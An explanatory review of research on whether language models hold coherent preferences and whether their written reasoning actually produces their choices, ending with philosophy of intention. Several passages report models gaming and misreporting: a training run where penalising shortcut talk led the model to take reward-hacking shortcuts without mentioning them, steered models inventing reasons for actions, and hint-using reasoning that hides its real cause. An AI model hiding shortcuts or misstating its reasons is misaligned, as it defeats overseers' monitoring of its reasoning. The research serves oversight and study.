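Tak and colleagues tested whether models with and without "thinking" (writing a chain of thought before the answer) satisfy the four axioms. For continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. A consistent chooser switches once, from the certain $20 to the gamble. For independence, they checked whether adding the same extra prize to both options reversed the choice, as it does in the Allais case.

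Thinking models satisfied the axioms more often, and their choices depended more on the amounts. With thinking on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure sum. In models without thinking, the payoff often hardly affected how frequently they gambled.

In the continuity and independence tests, however, the prompt told the model to maximise its money. Someone with that aim would choose B and D, and so never make the Allais choices, because B is worth $1.39 million on average against $1 million for A, and D is worth $500,000 against $110,000 for C. A model can therefore pass by following the instruction and doing the arithmetic, so passing is little evidence of what it prefers. The completeness and transitivity tests often didn't specify an aim, and thinking models also tended to maximise expected money in later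 gambles without being told to.

Even that tendency may reflect a guess about what the user expects. Tak and colleagues print a trace in which the model was asked whether it preferred $20 or $30. The trace includes a statement that the model couldn't receive money, and it alternates between "$30" and "indifferent" while speculating about which answer the user expected.

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested language models for the pattern described by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. It covered GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without thinking. The two that reasoned at length were no less susceptible to this pattern than the others.

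The two results are compatible because Payne's options all had the same average value. Each scenario offered a choice between half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two points. A model that works out the averages can identify the better gamble in Tak and colleagues' test, but in Payne's it finds only a tie. In a territorial dispute, o3 correctly calculated that the three options had the same average, then took a risk in one version and negotiated in the other, each time giving reasons other than the averages.

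In medicine, GPT-5's decisions were less consistent with its stated probabilities at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest, unless the prompt included a probability (figures below). Reasoning therefore makes models more rational about gambles with stated odds, but it is doubtful that it does so elsewhere. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, also report that longer chains of thought improve rationality, with diminishing returns. However, they measure rationality by correct answers or a judge's verdict, so their result isn't about consistent preferences.

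Newer models have superseded all those that Payne tested, as well as GPT-5 and the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in other studies here. GPT-5.4, the most capable model in Wang and colleagues' experiments, also has successors. The newest models may well be more consistent, since both large preference studies found more consistency in more capable models. But that trend concerns preference cycles and is weaker evidence about sensitivity to wording.

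### When the question changes

A preference for one outcome over another shouldn't depend on how someone describes them. In Payne's sports scenario, the models chose the riskiest play 86% of the time in the "loss" version and 1% of the time in the "gain" version. The effect reversed in a scenario about changing careers, where the models took the safe option 87% of the time in the loss version and 42% in the gain version. In a business merger scenario, the wording made almost no difference. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 similar problems in mathematical notation, both labeled the options equivalent every time.

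The sports result is the most dramatic but the least convincing, because its two versions describe different situations. In one, the score is level with two minutes left, while in the other the team is 15 points behind. An extra half point could win the first game but not the second, so a coach who only wants to win has good reason to play safe when level and gamble when far behind. A proper test of wording keeps the facts fixed, for example by telling one group that 200 of 600 people will live and another that 400 will die. Payne's study is good evidence that the story around a gamble affects models' choices, but weaker evidence that models respond differently to the same facts when the wording changes.

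Tak and colleagues kept the gambles fixed and changed the instructions around them. When told to pretend to be afraid, the models almost stopped gambling, whatever the odds. The researchers also found that the models named lower prices for selling a mug or an umbrella than for buying it, whereas people usually ask more for things they own. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions.

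A model that chooses differently when told to pretend to be afraid isn't obviously inconsistent. It is doing what the user asked, and an actor who plays a coward on Monday and a gambler on Tuesday hasn't changed her mind about risk. Andrews suggests giving a model one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within the role. That is a sensible test, but it makes step 3 a more modest claim, because the consistent preferences may belong to the role, and a model can play many roles.

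### The same choices under different beliefs

A choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences, so the choice alone doesn't reveal either. Suppose a doctor treats a patient for a suspected infection. By the rule for the loan threshold, treating makes sense if

cost of a missed infection / cost of needless treatment > (1 − p) / p,

where p is the probability of infection. If the doctor thinks that p is 50%, her choice shows only that she considers a missed infection worse than needless treatment. If she thinks it is 5%, she must consider it more than 19 times as bad. Someone who doesn't know what she believes can't tell a cautious doctor from a pessimistic one.

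Some apparent biases have the same ambiguity. Tak and colleagues let models bet on drawing a red ball from one of two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and the other with an unknown mixture. Most models nearly always chose the first urn. This could reflect a dislike of uncertainty or an expectation that the second urn held mostly black balls. To rule out the second explanation, the experimenter would also have to offer the bet on black.

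In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured four models' beliefs separately from their decisions. They gave the models descriptions of patients with possible heart disease, diabetes or childhood illnesses. One prompt asked how likely the condition was, and another asked the model to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers then calculated which relative penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral would best explain the decisions. They counted how many decisions were consistent with those penalties and the stated probabilities, then repeated the count using the penalties the models reported when asked.

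| Model | Decisions that fit the costs it reported | Decisions that fit the inferred costs | The same, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |

The middle figures are fairly high, but some models deferred almost every time in some tests. If a doctor refers every patient to a specialist, her choices are perfectly consistent with the view that referral has no downside, but we learn very little from them about how she would weigh the two kinds of error. Consistency is better evidence of preferences when the choices vary and could easily have conflicted.

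The last column is harder to reconcile with stable preferences. The added probability was the model's own estimate, so it should have changed nothing, but the models deferred less and the costs that best explained their decisions changed considerably. The models seem not to have fully used their own estimates until they were shown the numbers, and seeing them also seems to have changed how the models weighed the errors. Users couldn't reliably set those weights either. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5 which costs to use, the inferred costs moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

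Helzner approaches the problem by measuring how closely choices track expected utility, on a scale from chance to perfection. The method uses softmax, the formula that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities, but applies it to the options' expected utilities:

P(option) = exp(α × EU(option)) / the sum of exp(α × EU) over all the options.

If α is 0, the choices are random. As α grows, the chance that the model picks the best option approaches 100%. For two options with expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the model picks the better one 88% of the time when α is 10 and 99.8% of the time when it is 30. The measure doesn't require a list of correct answers, so it is useful for work like handling insurance claims, where experts may disagree about what to do.

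In simulations, Helzner could recover α well but could infer little about the beliefs and utilities behind the choices, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. In a trial, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted insurance claims and bet on urns at different sampling temperatures. A clear pattern in α appeared in two of the four combinations of model and task. Helzner presents the trial as an illustration of the method, and it is not a sound basis for ranking the two models.

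### Orderly choices without preferences

Suppose a program always picks the hotel whose name comes first alphabetically. Its choices are complete and transitive, and they fit a utility function that assigns a higher value to the Adelphi than to the Bristol. Few people would say that the program prefers the Adelphi, except in the weaker sense. So step 2 needs more than a good fit to support preferences in the stronger sense.

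Some of the rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found are very strange. They estimated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it might deny valuing one country's people more than another's. The researchers take this as a sign of hidden values. It could also be an accident of how often the training text mentions different countries in different contexts, which shows up only when someone forces the model to choose between them.

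One way to tell these apart is to see whether the ranking affects anything else. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the rankings aren't just a product of the "A or B" format. But naming a painting is still only answering a question about a hypothetical choice, and people who really want something also tend to work for it.

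Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do better work when it could bring about an outcome they prefer. They first ranked outcomes by the preferences of each of seven models, including outcomes in which a given number of people of some nationality or religion would be saved. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They promised the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which ranked high for that model in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promise.

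Work the models did for an outcome they favoured won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The favoured outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling the models to try hard improved their work in 25 of the 28, so they could have done better. Promised consequences did have some effect, since the models' work got worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful.

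Models could still have preferences despite this result. A decent writer who would rather save one group of people than another might still do her best for both. But the models also did no better when promised a favoured outcome than when promised none, and most people would surely try harder if lives depended on it. The models might also not believe that an essay competition will save anyone, though it would then be odd for promises of harm to have an effect. Zhou and Ackerman also mention earlier work by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

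On balance, the experiments support step 3 for simple choices between two outcomes, at least in the more capable models. They support step 2 in the weaker sense, since the choices are regular enough to predict. They give much less reason to think that a model wants the outcomes it ranks highly, because its rankings predict its answers well but had no detectable effect on its work.

### Training models to be coherent

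Andrews proposes a penalty for inconsistency that could be used both to test models and to train them. Suppose a model says there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. Someone could charge it 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. The model would spend $1.10 and win exactly $1, whatever the weather. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a guaranteed loss like this exactly when no coherent probability distribution matches it. A computer can therefore use the size of the loss to measure incoherence, without waiting to see whether it rains. Andrews describes similar tests for choices among goods and among investments.

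Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained six small open models to act on their own beliefs. In one case, a model reads about a student who passed no first-year courses, estimates the probability that the student will drop out, and then decides whether to offer extra support. Needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. The researchers presented such problems in eight ways, including as insurance, bets, and choices between certain and uncertain payments.

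Before training, when the models had to answer directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Mentioning the costs of support also shifted the probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for random variation, even though those costs don't affect whether the student will drop out. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% in three of the better models, but it helped the smallest models much less.

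The training examples paired each model's original probability with the action that followed from it, so they taught the models how to act on their beliefs without giving them new facts about students. After training, three of the models contradicted themselves on fewer than 2% of problems of a familiar kind when they reasoned first. What they learned carried over well to new subjects, but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. Models that answered directly got between 16% and 43% of decisions wrong when the costs were presented in a type of format left out of training, which suggests that they had partly learned the formats and not just the rule.

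The researchers also replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence. A coherent decision-maker should then refuse to choose, because no threshold exists. When untrained models answered directly, they correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six models did so at least 93% of the time. The best arrangement used one trained model to check whether the problem was complete and another to solve it if it was. For five of the six models, this arrangement got between 88% and 99% of cases entirely right.

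Training like this makes a model better at applying costs that someone else has set, like the canteen buyer, but gives it no goals of its own. It also doesn't make the model's beliefs accurate. If a model estimates that a student has a 5% chance of dropping out, withholding support is the coherent choice, even if the real chance is 60%.

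## Deliberation, and whether stated reasoning produces the choice

Consistent choices don't show how a model made them, including whether it weighed its options first. The model that compares three antibiotics and recommends one has made a broad decision only if the comparison helped produce the recommendation.

To deliberate is to weigh reasons in a way that could change the choice. A hiring panel isn't deliberating about whom to hire if the director has already given someone the job, however good the discussion is. But deliberation doesn't have to change anyone's mind. A panel that starts out favouring Ana, looks for problems with her application and finds none has still deliberated, as long as a serious problem would have led it to choose someone else.

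When people ask whether a model really deliberated in its chain of thought, they may want to know whether the text caused the choice, whether the text gives the true cause, or whether the network weighed reasons without writing them down. These questions can have different answers. For example, the text can cause a choice without giving the true reason for it, as when a model writes "too little experience" because the applicant has a foreign name, then rejects the applicant because of what it wrote.

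### Predicting the choice before the reasoning starts

As a network processes a text, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers to find out what information they carry. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used probes to test whether reasoning models settle on an action before they write any reasoning.

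The researchers gave two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests from two test sets, When2Call and BFCL. Each request came with a list of tools, and sometimes none was suitable. The researchers recorded whether the model called a tool. They then trained probes to predict, from the activations just before the first word of reasoning, whether the model would call one, and tested the probes on cases not used in training.

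They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random case in which the model called a tool than to a random case in which it didn't. Suppose a probe scores three tool cases at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two non-tool cases at 0.5 and 0.1. The tool case scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a tool case with a non-tool case, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

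The AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both collections, and above 0.95 in three of the four settings. It fell soon after the reasoning began, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction at the start matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

This shows that the activations contain information about the coming action, but not that the model has already decided. The action may be predictable from the text before the model has made any decision. For example, if a user asks for a song and the only tool changes the volume, anyone who reads the request can guess that no tool call will follow. Researchers can test for this by comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text, but the main analysis here doesn't include that comparison.

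A similar problem affects *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025), in which a probe predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem after about four words of reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.84. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting difficulty. When easy and hard problems were tested separately, the AUROC fell to 0.77 for the easy ones and 0.72 for the hard ones. Even an accurate prediction that a model will solve a problem doesn't show that the model already has the answer.

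### Steering the early signal

Esakkiraja and colleagues also changed the activations to see whether the action would change, a method called steering. They averaged the activations from cases with a tool call and subtracted the average from cases without one. The difference, v, is a direction in the space of activations that roughly separates the two. They then replaced the activations h at one layer with

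h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away. Each figure in the table comes from 100 new cases, with reasoning switched on and the strongest steering.

| Model and test | Tool calls that steering prevented | Tool calls that steering induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
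| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Any strong enough disturbance might change what a model does, so the researchers also tried a direction of similar size from an unrelated task about whether statements are true or false. It changed none of the actions. The effect therefore depends on the particular direction, but even the original direction doesn't determine the outcome, since in many cases the action stayed the same.

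The reasoning often justified the new action. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted in its reasoning that the tool was for volume, then concluded that it should set the volume to 100, and did so. In another case, the model would normally have searched for a salon in Pleasanton. When steered away from tools, it wrote nearly three times as much, mostly about whether the city's name needed a state after it, and then asked the user for more details.

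Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered responses with the normal ones. They gave the same classification to 58 of the 62 tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. They classified 53 of these as calls supported by invented facts, settings or user wishes.

These cases are good evidence that a chain of thought can misstate why a model acts, but weaker evidence that the text has no effect on the action. The researchers calculated the steering direction from activations that preceded the reasoning, but they applied it throughout the reasoning as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the early state alone was enough to change the action. Steering also worked better with reasoning switched on, inducing tool calls in 62% of Qwen3-4B's When2Call cases, compared with 29% without reasoning. This difference suggests that the text does affect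 the action. Steering may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the action.

### Interrupting the reasoning

Researchers can also find out what a model would answer if it had to stop reasoning early. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this with a method called forced answer completion. They let a model finish its reasoning, then split the text into sentences. Before the first sentence and after every sentence, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, added the opening words of an answer and had the model complete it.

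This produces a series of answers, such as C, C, B, C, D, D, D for a multiple-choice question. In this example, the last change comes at the fifth answer, and the two sentences after it made no difference to the result. Brief switches like the one to B are common, so the researchers also calculated their results ignoring any new answer that didn't last for several sentences.

On average, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change, but these averages combine very different tasks.

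| Task for Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed | Never changed, ignoring brief switches |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 99% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 59% | 67% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 63% |
| Numerical problems | 19% | 24% |

The paper's title fits tool choice well but numerical problems badly. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 60 on numerical ones. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, the answer changed 73% of the time. The steering experiments used decisions about whether to call a tool. These may be as easy to settle early as the choice of which tool to use, so the results may not extend to harder problems.

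An answer may depend partly on the reasoning even if it never changes. The panel that favoured Ana from the start would have named her whenever someone interrupted it, but the interruptions wouldn't have shown what could change its mind. To find out what could change the model's answer, the researchers would have to add a new fact to the request or the reasoning, such as a warning that the chosen tool is out of service, and see whether the model answered differently.

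The 760 tokens may similarly include checks that could have exposed a mistake but didn't. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to detect when an answer had settled, and used it to stop the reasoning early. This removed about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. So most of the omitted text was unnecessary for getting the right answer, but a little of it mattered.

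### A decision that forms as the model writes

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) reported a very different result for Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of the model in the other two studies. The model read part of a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak. Speaking was the right choice in only about 13% of cases, such as when the group had accepted a false claim.

Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.664. A classifier given only the text of the conversation achieved 0.631, so the activations added very little information. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976, but a probe at that point may simply detect the conclusion the model has just written, so this result doesn't show that the reasoning produced the decision. The low AUROC before the reasoning is more informative. It gives little sign that the model had already decided,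 though a more complex probe might have found that it had.

Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the same model to give its decision immediately, without reasoning. A probe could predict that version's decisions almost perfectly (0.997) before it answered, while a text-only classifier scored 0.621. The method can therefore detect an early decision when there is one. We also shouldn't expect a single answer to whether language models decide before they reason, since training changed the answer for this one.

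To test whether the model's reasoning affected its decisions about whether to speak, researchers cut the reasoning off halfway. This changed many decisions. With reasoning switched off, the original model spoke at almost every opportunity, and any disruption seemed to push it back towards that habit, so much of the effect came from the disruption rather than the loss of particular reasons. But replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more decisions, so the content had a modest effect of its own.

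The differences between these studies probably have more to do with the tasks than with any general fact about models. A request for a song makes it obvious whether a volume control matches, but it is harder to tell whether a group needs correcting, and the words of the conversation alone didn't predict it. However, the model sizes and experimental controls also differed, and nobody has run both tests on the same model and task.

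### When the text controls the action

The most direct way to test whether reasoning affects a choice is to substitute different reasoning. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* with a driving model that takes in camera images, writes its reasoning and then gives a direction. They measured its navigation by F1, a score from 0 to 100% that falls when the model gives a direction where it shouldn't and when it fails to give one where it should. The model scored 72.14% with its own reasoning and 11.84% with substituted reasoning that didn't match the scene.

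They also kept the model's own description of the scene and changed only the direction words, for example from "left" to "right". The score was then 16.80%. The model followed the conclusion in the text even though the road in the images hadn't changed.

The effect was much smaller when the model had to plot a path instead of naming a direction. Its average error rose from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with the mismatched reasoning and to 1.88 with the changed direction words. A sentence that ends in "turn left" almost determines the direction but doesn't specify most of the path.

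Text that comes before an action can control it, but the model may not have weighed any options while writing that text. It may have settled on left as soon as it processed the images, written "turn left" and then copied the word into its answer. Replacing the word would still change the answer. Similarly, a receptionist who passes on a doctor's instructions determines what the patient does without making the medical decision.

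Lin and colleagues found some support for this possibility when they trained the model to give the direction first and explain it afterwards. An explanation that comes after a choice can't have caused it, yet the score rose to 74.50%, compared with 73.49% for a version without any reasoning. In a test with a robot arm, the success rate was 62.0% without reasoning, 67.1% with reasoning first and 69.2% with the action first. The explanations therefore seem to have been useful as training material.

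Reasoning before choosing did help a less thoroughly trained driving model, raising its score from 63.73% to 68.89%. It also helped the better model slightly when the researchers trained it on shorter, better organised reasoning. These were quick decisions about what to do in a visible scene, so the results don't show that planning a long journey would work as well without written steps.

### When a task needs written steps

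For some tasks, there is a mathematical argument that a model can't do without its chain of thought. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, set it out for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models:

1. To produce one token, a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives it more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers.
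2. The network can take further steps in sequence only by writing a token and reading it back.
3. Some tasks need more steps in sequence as they get longer.
4. So on a long enough task of this kind, a transformer that doesn't use the content of its reasoning can do no better than the best calculation with a fixed number of layers.

The researchers call that best possible accuracy the ceiling of the task. Their test problem amounts to following an object through a series of rotations that can leave it in any of 60 orientations. The order of the rotations matters, so counting how many there are of each kind isn't enough, and the ceiling for long series is the accuracy of guessing, about 1.7%. Small transformers that had learned to write down the orientation after each rotation were always right, even with 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced this text with filler, accuracy fell to between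 1.5% and 1.9%.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, solved 62% of problems with four rotations when it could finish its reasoning, and at most 3% when filler replaced the reasoning. On mathematics problems, erasing the reasoning reduced the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows the ceiling for those problems, so the theorem doesn't predict these drops, but they show how much the models relied on the text.

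Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the model had already finished the argument and needed only the sentence with the answer. When the researchers kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the 2024 AIME, the kept text contained the answer to 38% of the problems, and the model got 33% right. The argument still mattered, because the model was working out the answer as it wrote, much as someone does long multiplication on paper.

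This also helps explain why models settle tool choices early and numerical answers late. Sorting a request into one of a few categories may take very few sequential steps, in which case the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. The antibiotic recommendation could take few steps or many. Noticing that a patient is allergic to penicillin takes one step, while adjusting a dose for weight, then for kidney function, then for another drug takes several, each dependent on the one before.

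The argument doesn't require the text to be an honest explanation, or even readable by people. It also allows for a lot of computation that isn't written down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) calculates an upper limit on how many simple operations a network can perform one after another between readable tokens. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, the limit is 11,662, though the model may use far fewer for any reasoning that we would recognise.

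Other designs raise the limit on unwritten steps. If a network carries information from token to token in its activations, as recurrent networks do, the number of these steps can grow with the length of the text. The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). In published research under that name, a network runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. A fixed number of repeats still limits the steps between tokens but allows more of them, so the reasoning of such models may be harder to follow from their text.

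### Whether the reasoning gives the true cause

Even when a model needs its chain of thought, the text can leave out what led to the answer. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful. In a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, the prompt contained sample questions whose right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and gave reasons that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that are now old, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by putting hints in questions. When a model used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time for Claude and about 39% for DeepSeek.

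A model can state a good reason for an action without having acted for that reason. In *Why2Speak*, further training made Qwen3-8B better at naming what was wrong in a conversation, raising the rate at which its stated reason matched the correct one from 38% to as much as 47%. Mendi and Bent point out that this improvement doesn't make the reasoning more faithful. A model that has learned what usually goes wrong in meetings could name the problem correctly but have spoken up for another reason.

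Training can also make reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run.

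In a comparable run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The 61% figure counts words, so the model may partly have learned to describe shortcuts in other terms, and it still mentioned nearly two-thirds of them at the end. But the rise in silent shortcuts suggests that the model didn't need to write about a shortcut to take one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run with the penalty as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

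When someone reads a chain of thought to check a decision, finding a plan to cheat is a strong reason to look more closely at the action. Finding no such plan is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, especially if training has punished the model for writing about cheating.

### Deliberation without written reasoning

If the driving model settles on a direction before writing anything, it might still have deliberated. Deliberation doesn't by definition require writing, and people often weigh reasons without speaking or writing. Whether the model deliberated depends on whether its network represents considerations for and against the options and whether these jointly affect the choice.

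Some evidence suggests that networks represent alternatives internally. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. Before the model started the line, its activations represented possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that word in the activations, it wrote a line that ended in "habit".

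Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied how answers to multiple-choice questions form across the layers of 28 open models. They estimated how many independent dimensions were needed to describe the activations at each layer. This number typically rose, peaked in the middle layers and then fell, and in most models a confident answer emerged near the peak. So an answer develops over many layers, even when the model writes nothing before giving it.

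A choice can develop gradually without any weighing of reasons. A coin that rolls along a table before it falls also takes time to settle, but reasons play no part in how it lands. To show that a network weighs reasons about antibiotics, researchers would need to find its representations of, say, the patient's allergy and the likely bacteria, and then show that strengthening or weakening each one shifts the recommendation in the appropriate direction. The steering experiments did something simpler by changing a signal for the action itself rather than for a reason behind it.

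A critic may say that even this wouldn't be enough, because deliberation involves being aware of reasons as reasons. An experienced nurse who sees at a glance that a patient is getting worse may be responding to breathing, colour and posture together, and many people would call that skilled perception, not deliberation. If so, a network that combines considerations in a single pass may also only be perceiving. The critic's view matches how we usually talk about people, but it makes the question depend on whether models are aware of anything, which none of these experiments tests.

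### People who invent reasons

People also give false accounts of their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. The shoppers explained their choices by features such as the knit or the feel of the fabric. When the researchers asked whether the position might have mattered, almost all of them denied it.

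In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they hadn't chosen. The participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many gave reasons for choosing the face they had been handed, sometimes citing earrings that only that face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

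Someone could use these studies to defend language models:

1. People often give invented reasons for their choices.
2. People nevertheless deliberate.
3. So the fact that a model gives invented reasons doesn't show that it doesn't deliberate.

This argument is sound, but it removes one objection to the claim that models deliberate without supporting the claim itself. Our belief that people deliberate rests on other evidence. For example, someone buying a house may spend weeks comparing it with another before choosing, and will usually back out on learning that the foundations are cracked.

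The stocking experiment is also a poor guide to such choices. Since the pairs were identical, the shoppers were picking rather than choosing, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, but the researchers asked them to explain a choice, so it isn't surprising that they made something up. Choice blindness is harder to dismiss, since the faces did differ. In a later experiment by Hall and colleagues, people filled in a survey of their moral opinions, and the researchers then secretly reversed some of the statements. Most participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked.

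The timing also differs. The participants in the photograph experiment explained a choice after making it, so their explanations can't have caused it. In this, the participants are most like the driving model that gave a direction first. A chain of thought usually comes before the action, and the experiments with erased and replaced reasoning show that it can change what happens next. In that respect, there is more reason to count the models' text as part of the deliberation than the participants' explanations.

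People can give better accounts of their choices with help. In a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, an interviewer guided participants back through how they had chosen a photograph before they explained the choice. With this help, they noticed 80% of the times their photograph had been swapped for another, compared with 33% without it. A similar improvement in a language model would be hard to interpret, because the model might only be producing the kind of account the interviewer wanted.

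The human studies show that people so often misreport their reasons that an accurate report can't be a requirement for saying someone deliberated. They should also make us more cautious about treating stated reasons as evidence of why a decision was made. A manager's explanation for rejecting an applicant may be as unreliable as a model's, so it is better to check whether the decision changes when the supposed reason does. Researchers already test employers this way by sending out applications that differ only in the name. Models are easier to test, because a model can be given the same patient's record a thousand times with a penicillin allergy and a thousand times without it. If it recommends penicillin equally often in both cases, the allergy made no difference, even if the model mentioned it in its reasoning.

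## Intention, commitment and responsibility

A doctor who weighs three antibiotics and settles on one intends to prescribe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, some philosophers think that making a decision means forming an intention, which settles a question such as which drug to prescribe. If they are right, a language model that recommends an antibiotic has decided on it only if the model can have intentions.

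### Acting for a reason

Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, whose work in the 1950s and 1960s shaped the modern philosophy of action, held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. A reason combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it. If you press a switch because you want to see the stairs and believe the switch will turn on the light, you press it intentionally. If the light also alerts a burglar, you alert him unintentionally, because you didn't know he was there. On their view, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are a single action, which is intentional under the first description but not under the second.

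Davidson also thought that the reason has to cause the action, and in the right way. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about what the right way is. The problem also affects AI research, because an experiment may show that a goal-like state in a network caused an output without showing that the system acted for a reason.

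Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a desire and a belief. Suppose you would like equally to visit Lisbon or Oslo in May, and believe you could do either. Once you decide on Lisbon, your desires and beliefs may stay the same, but you stop comparing the two cities, look for flights to Lisbon and turn down an invitation for that week. Bratman saw intentions as commitments that structure later planning, so that we don't have to keep deciding everything again.

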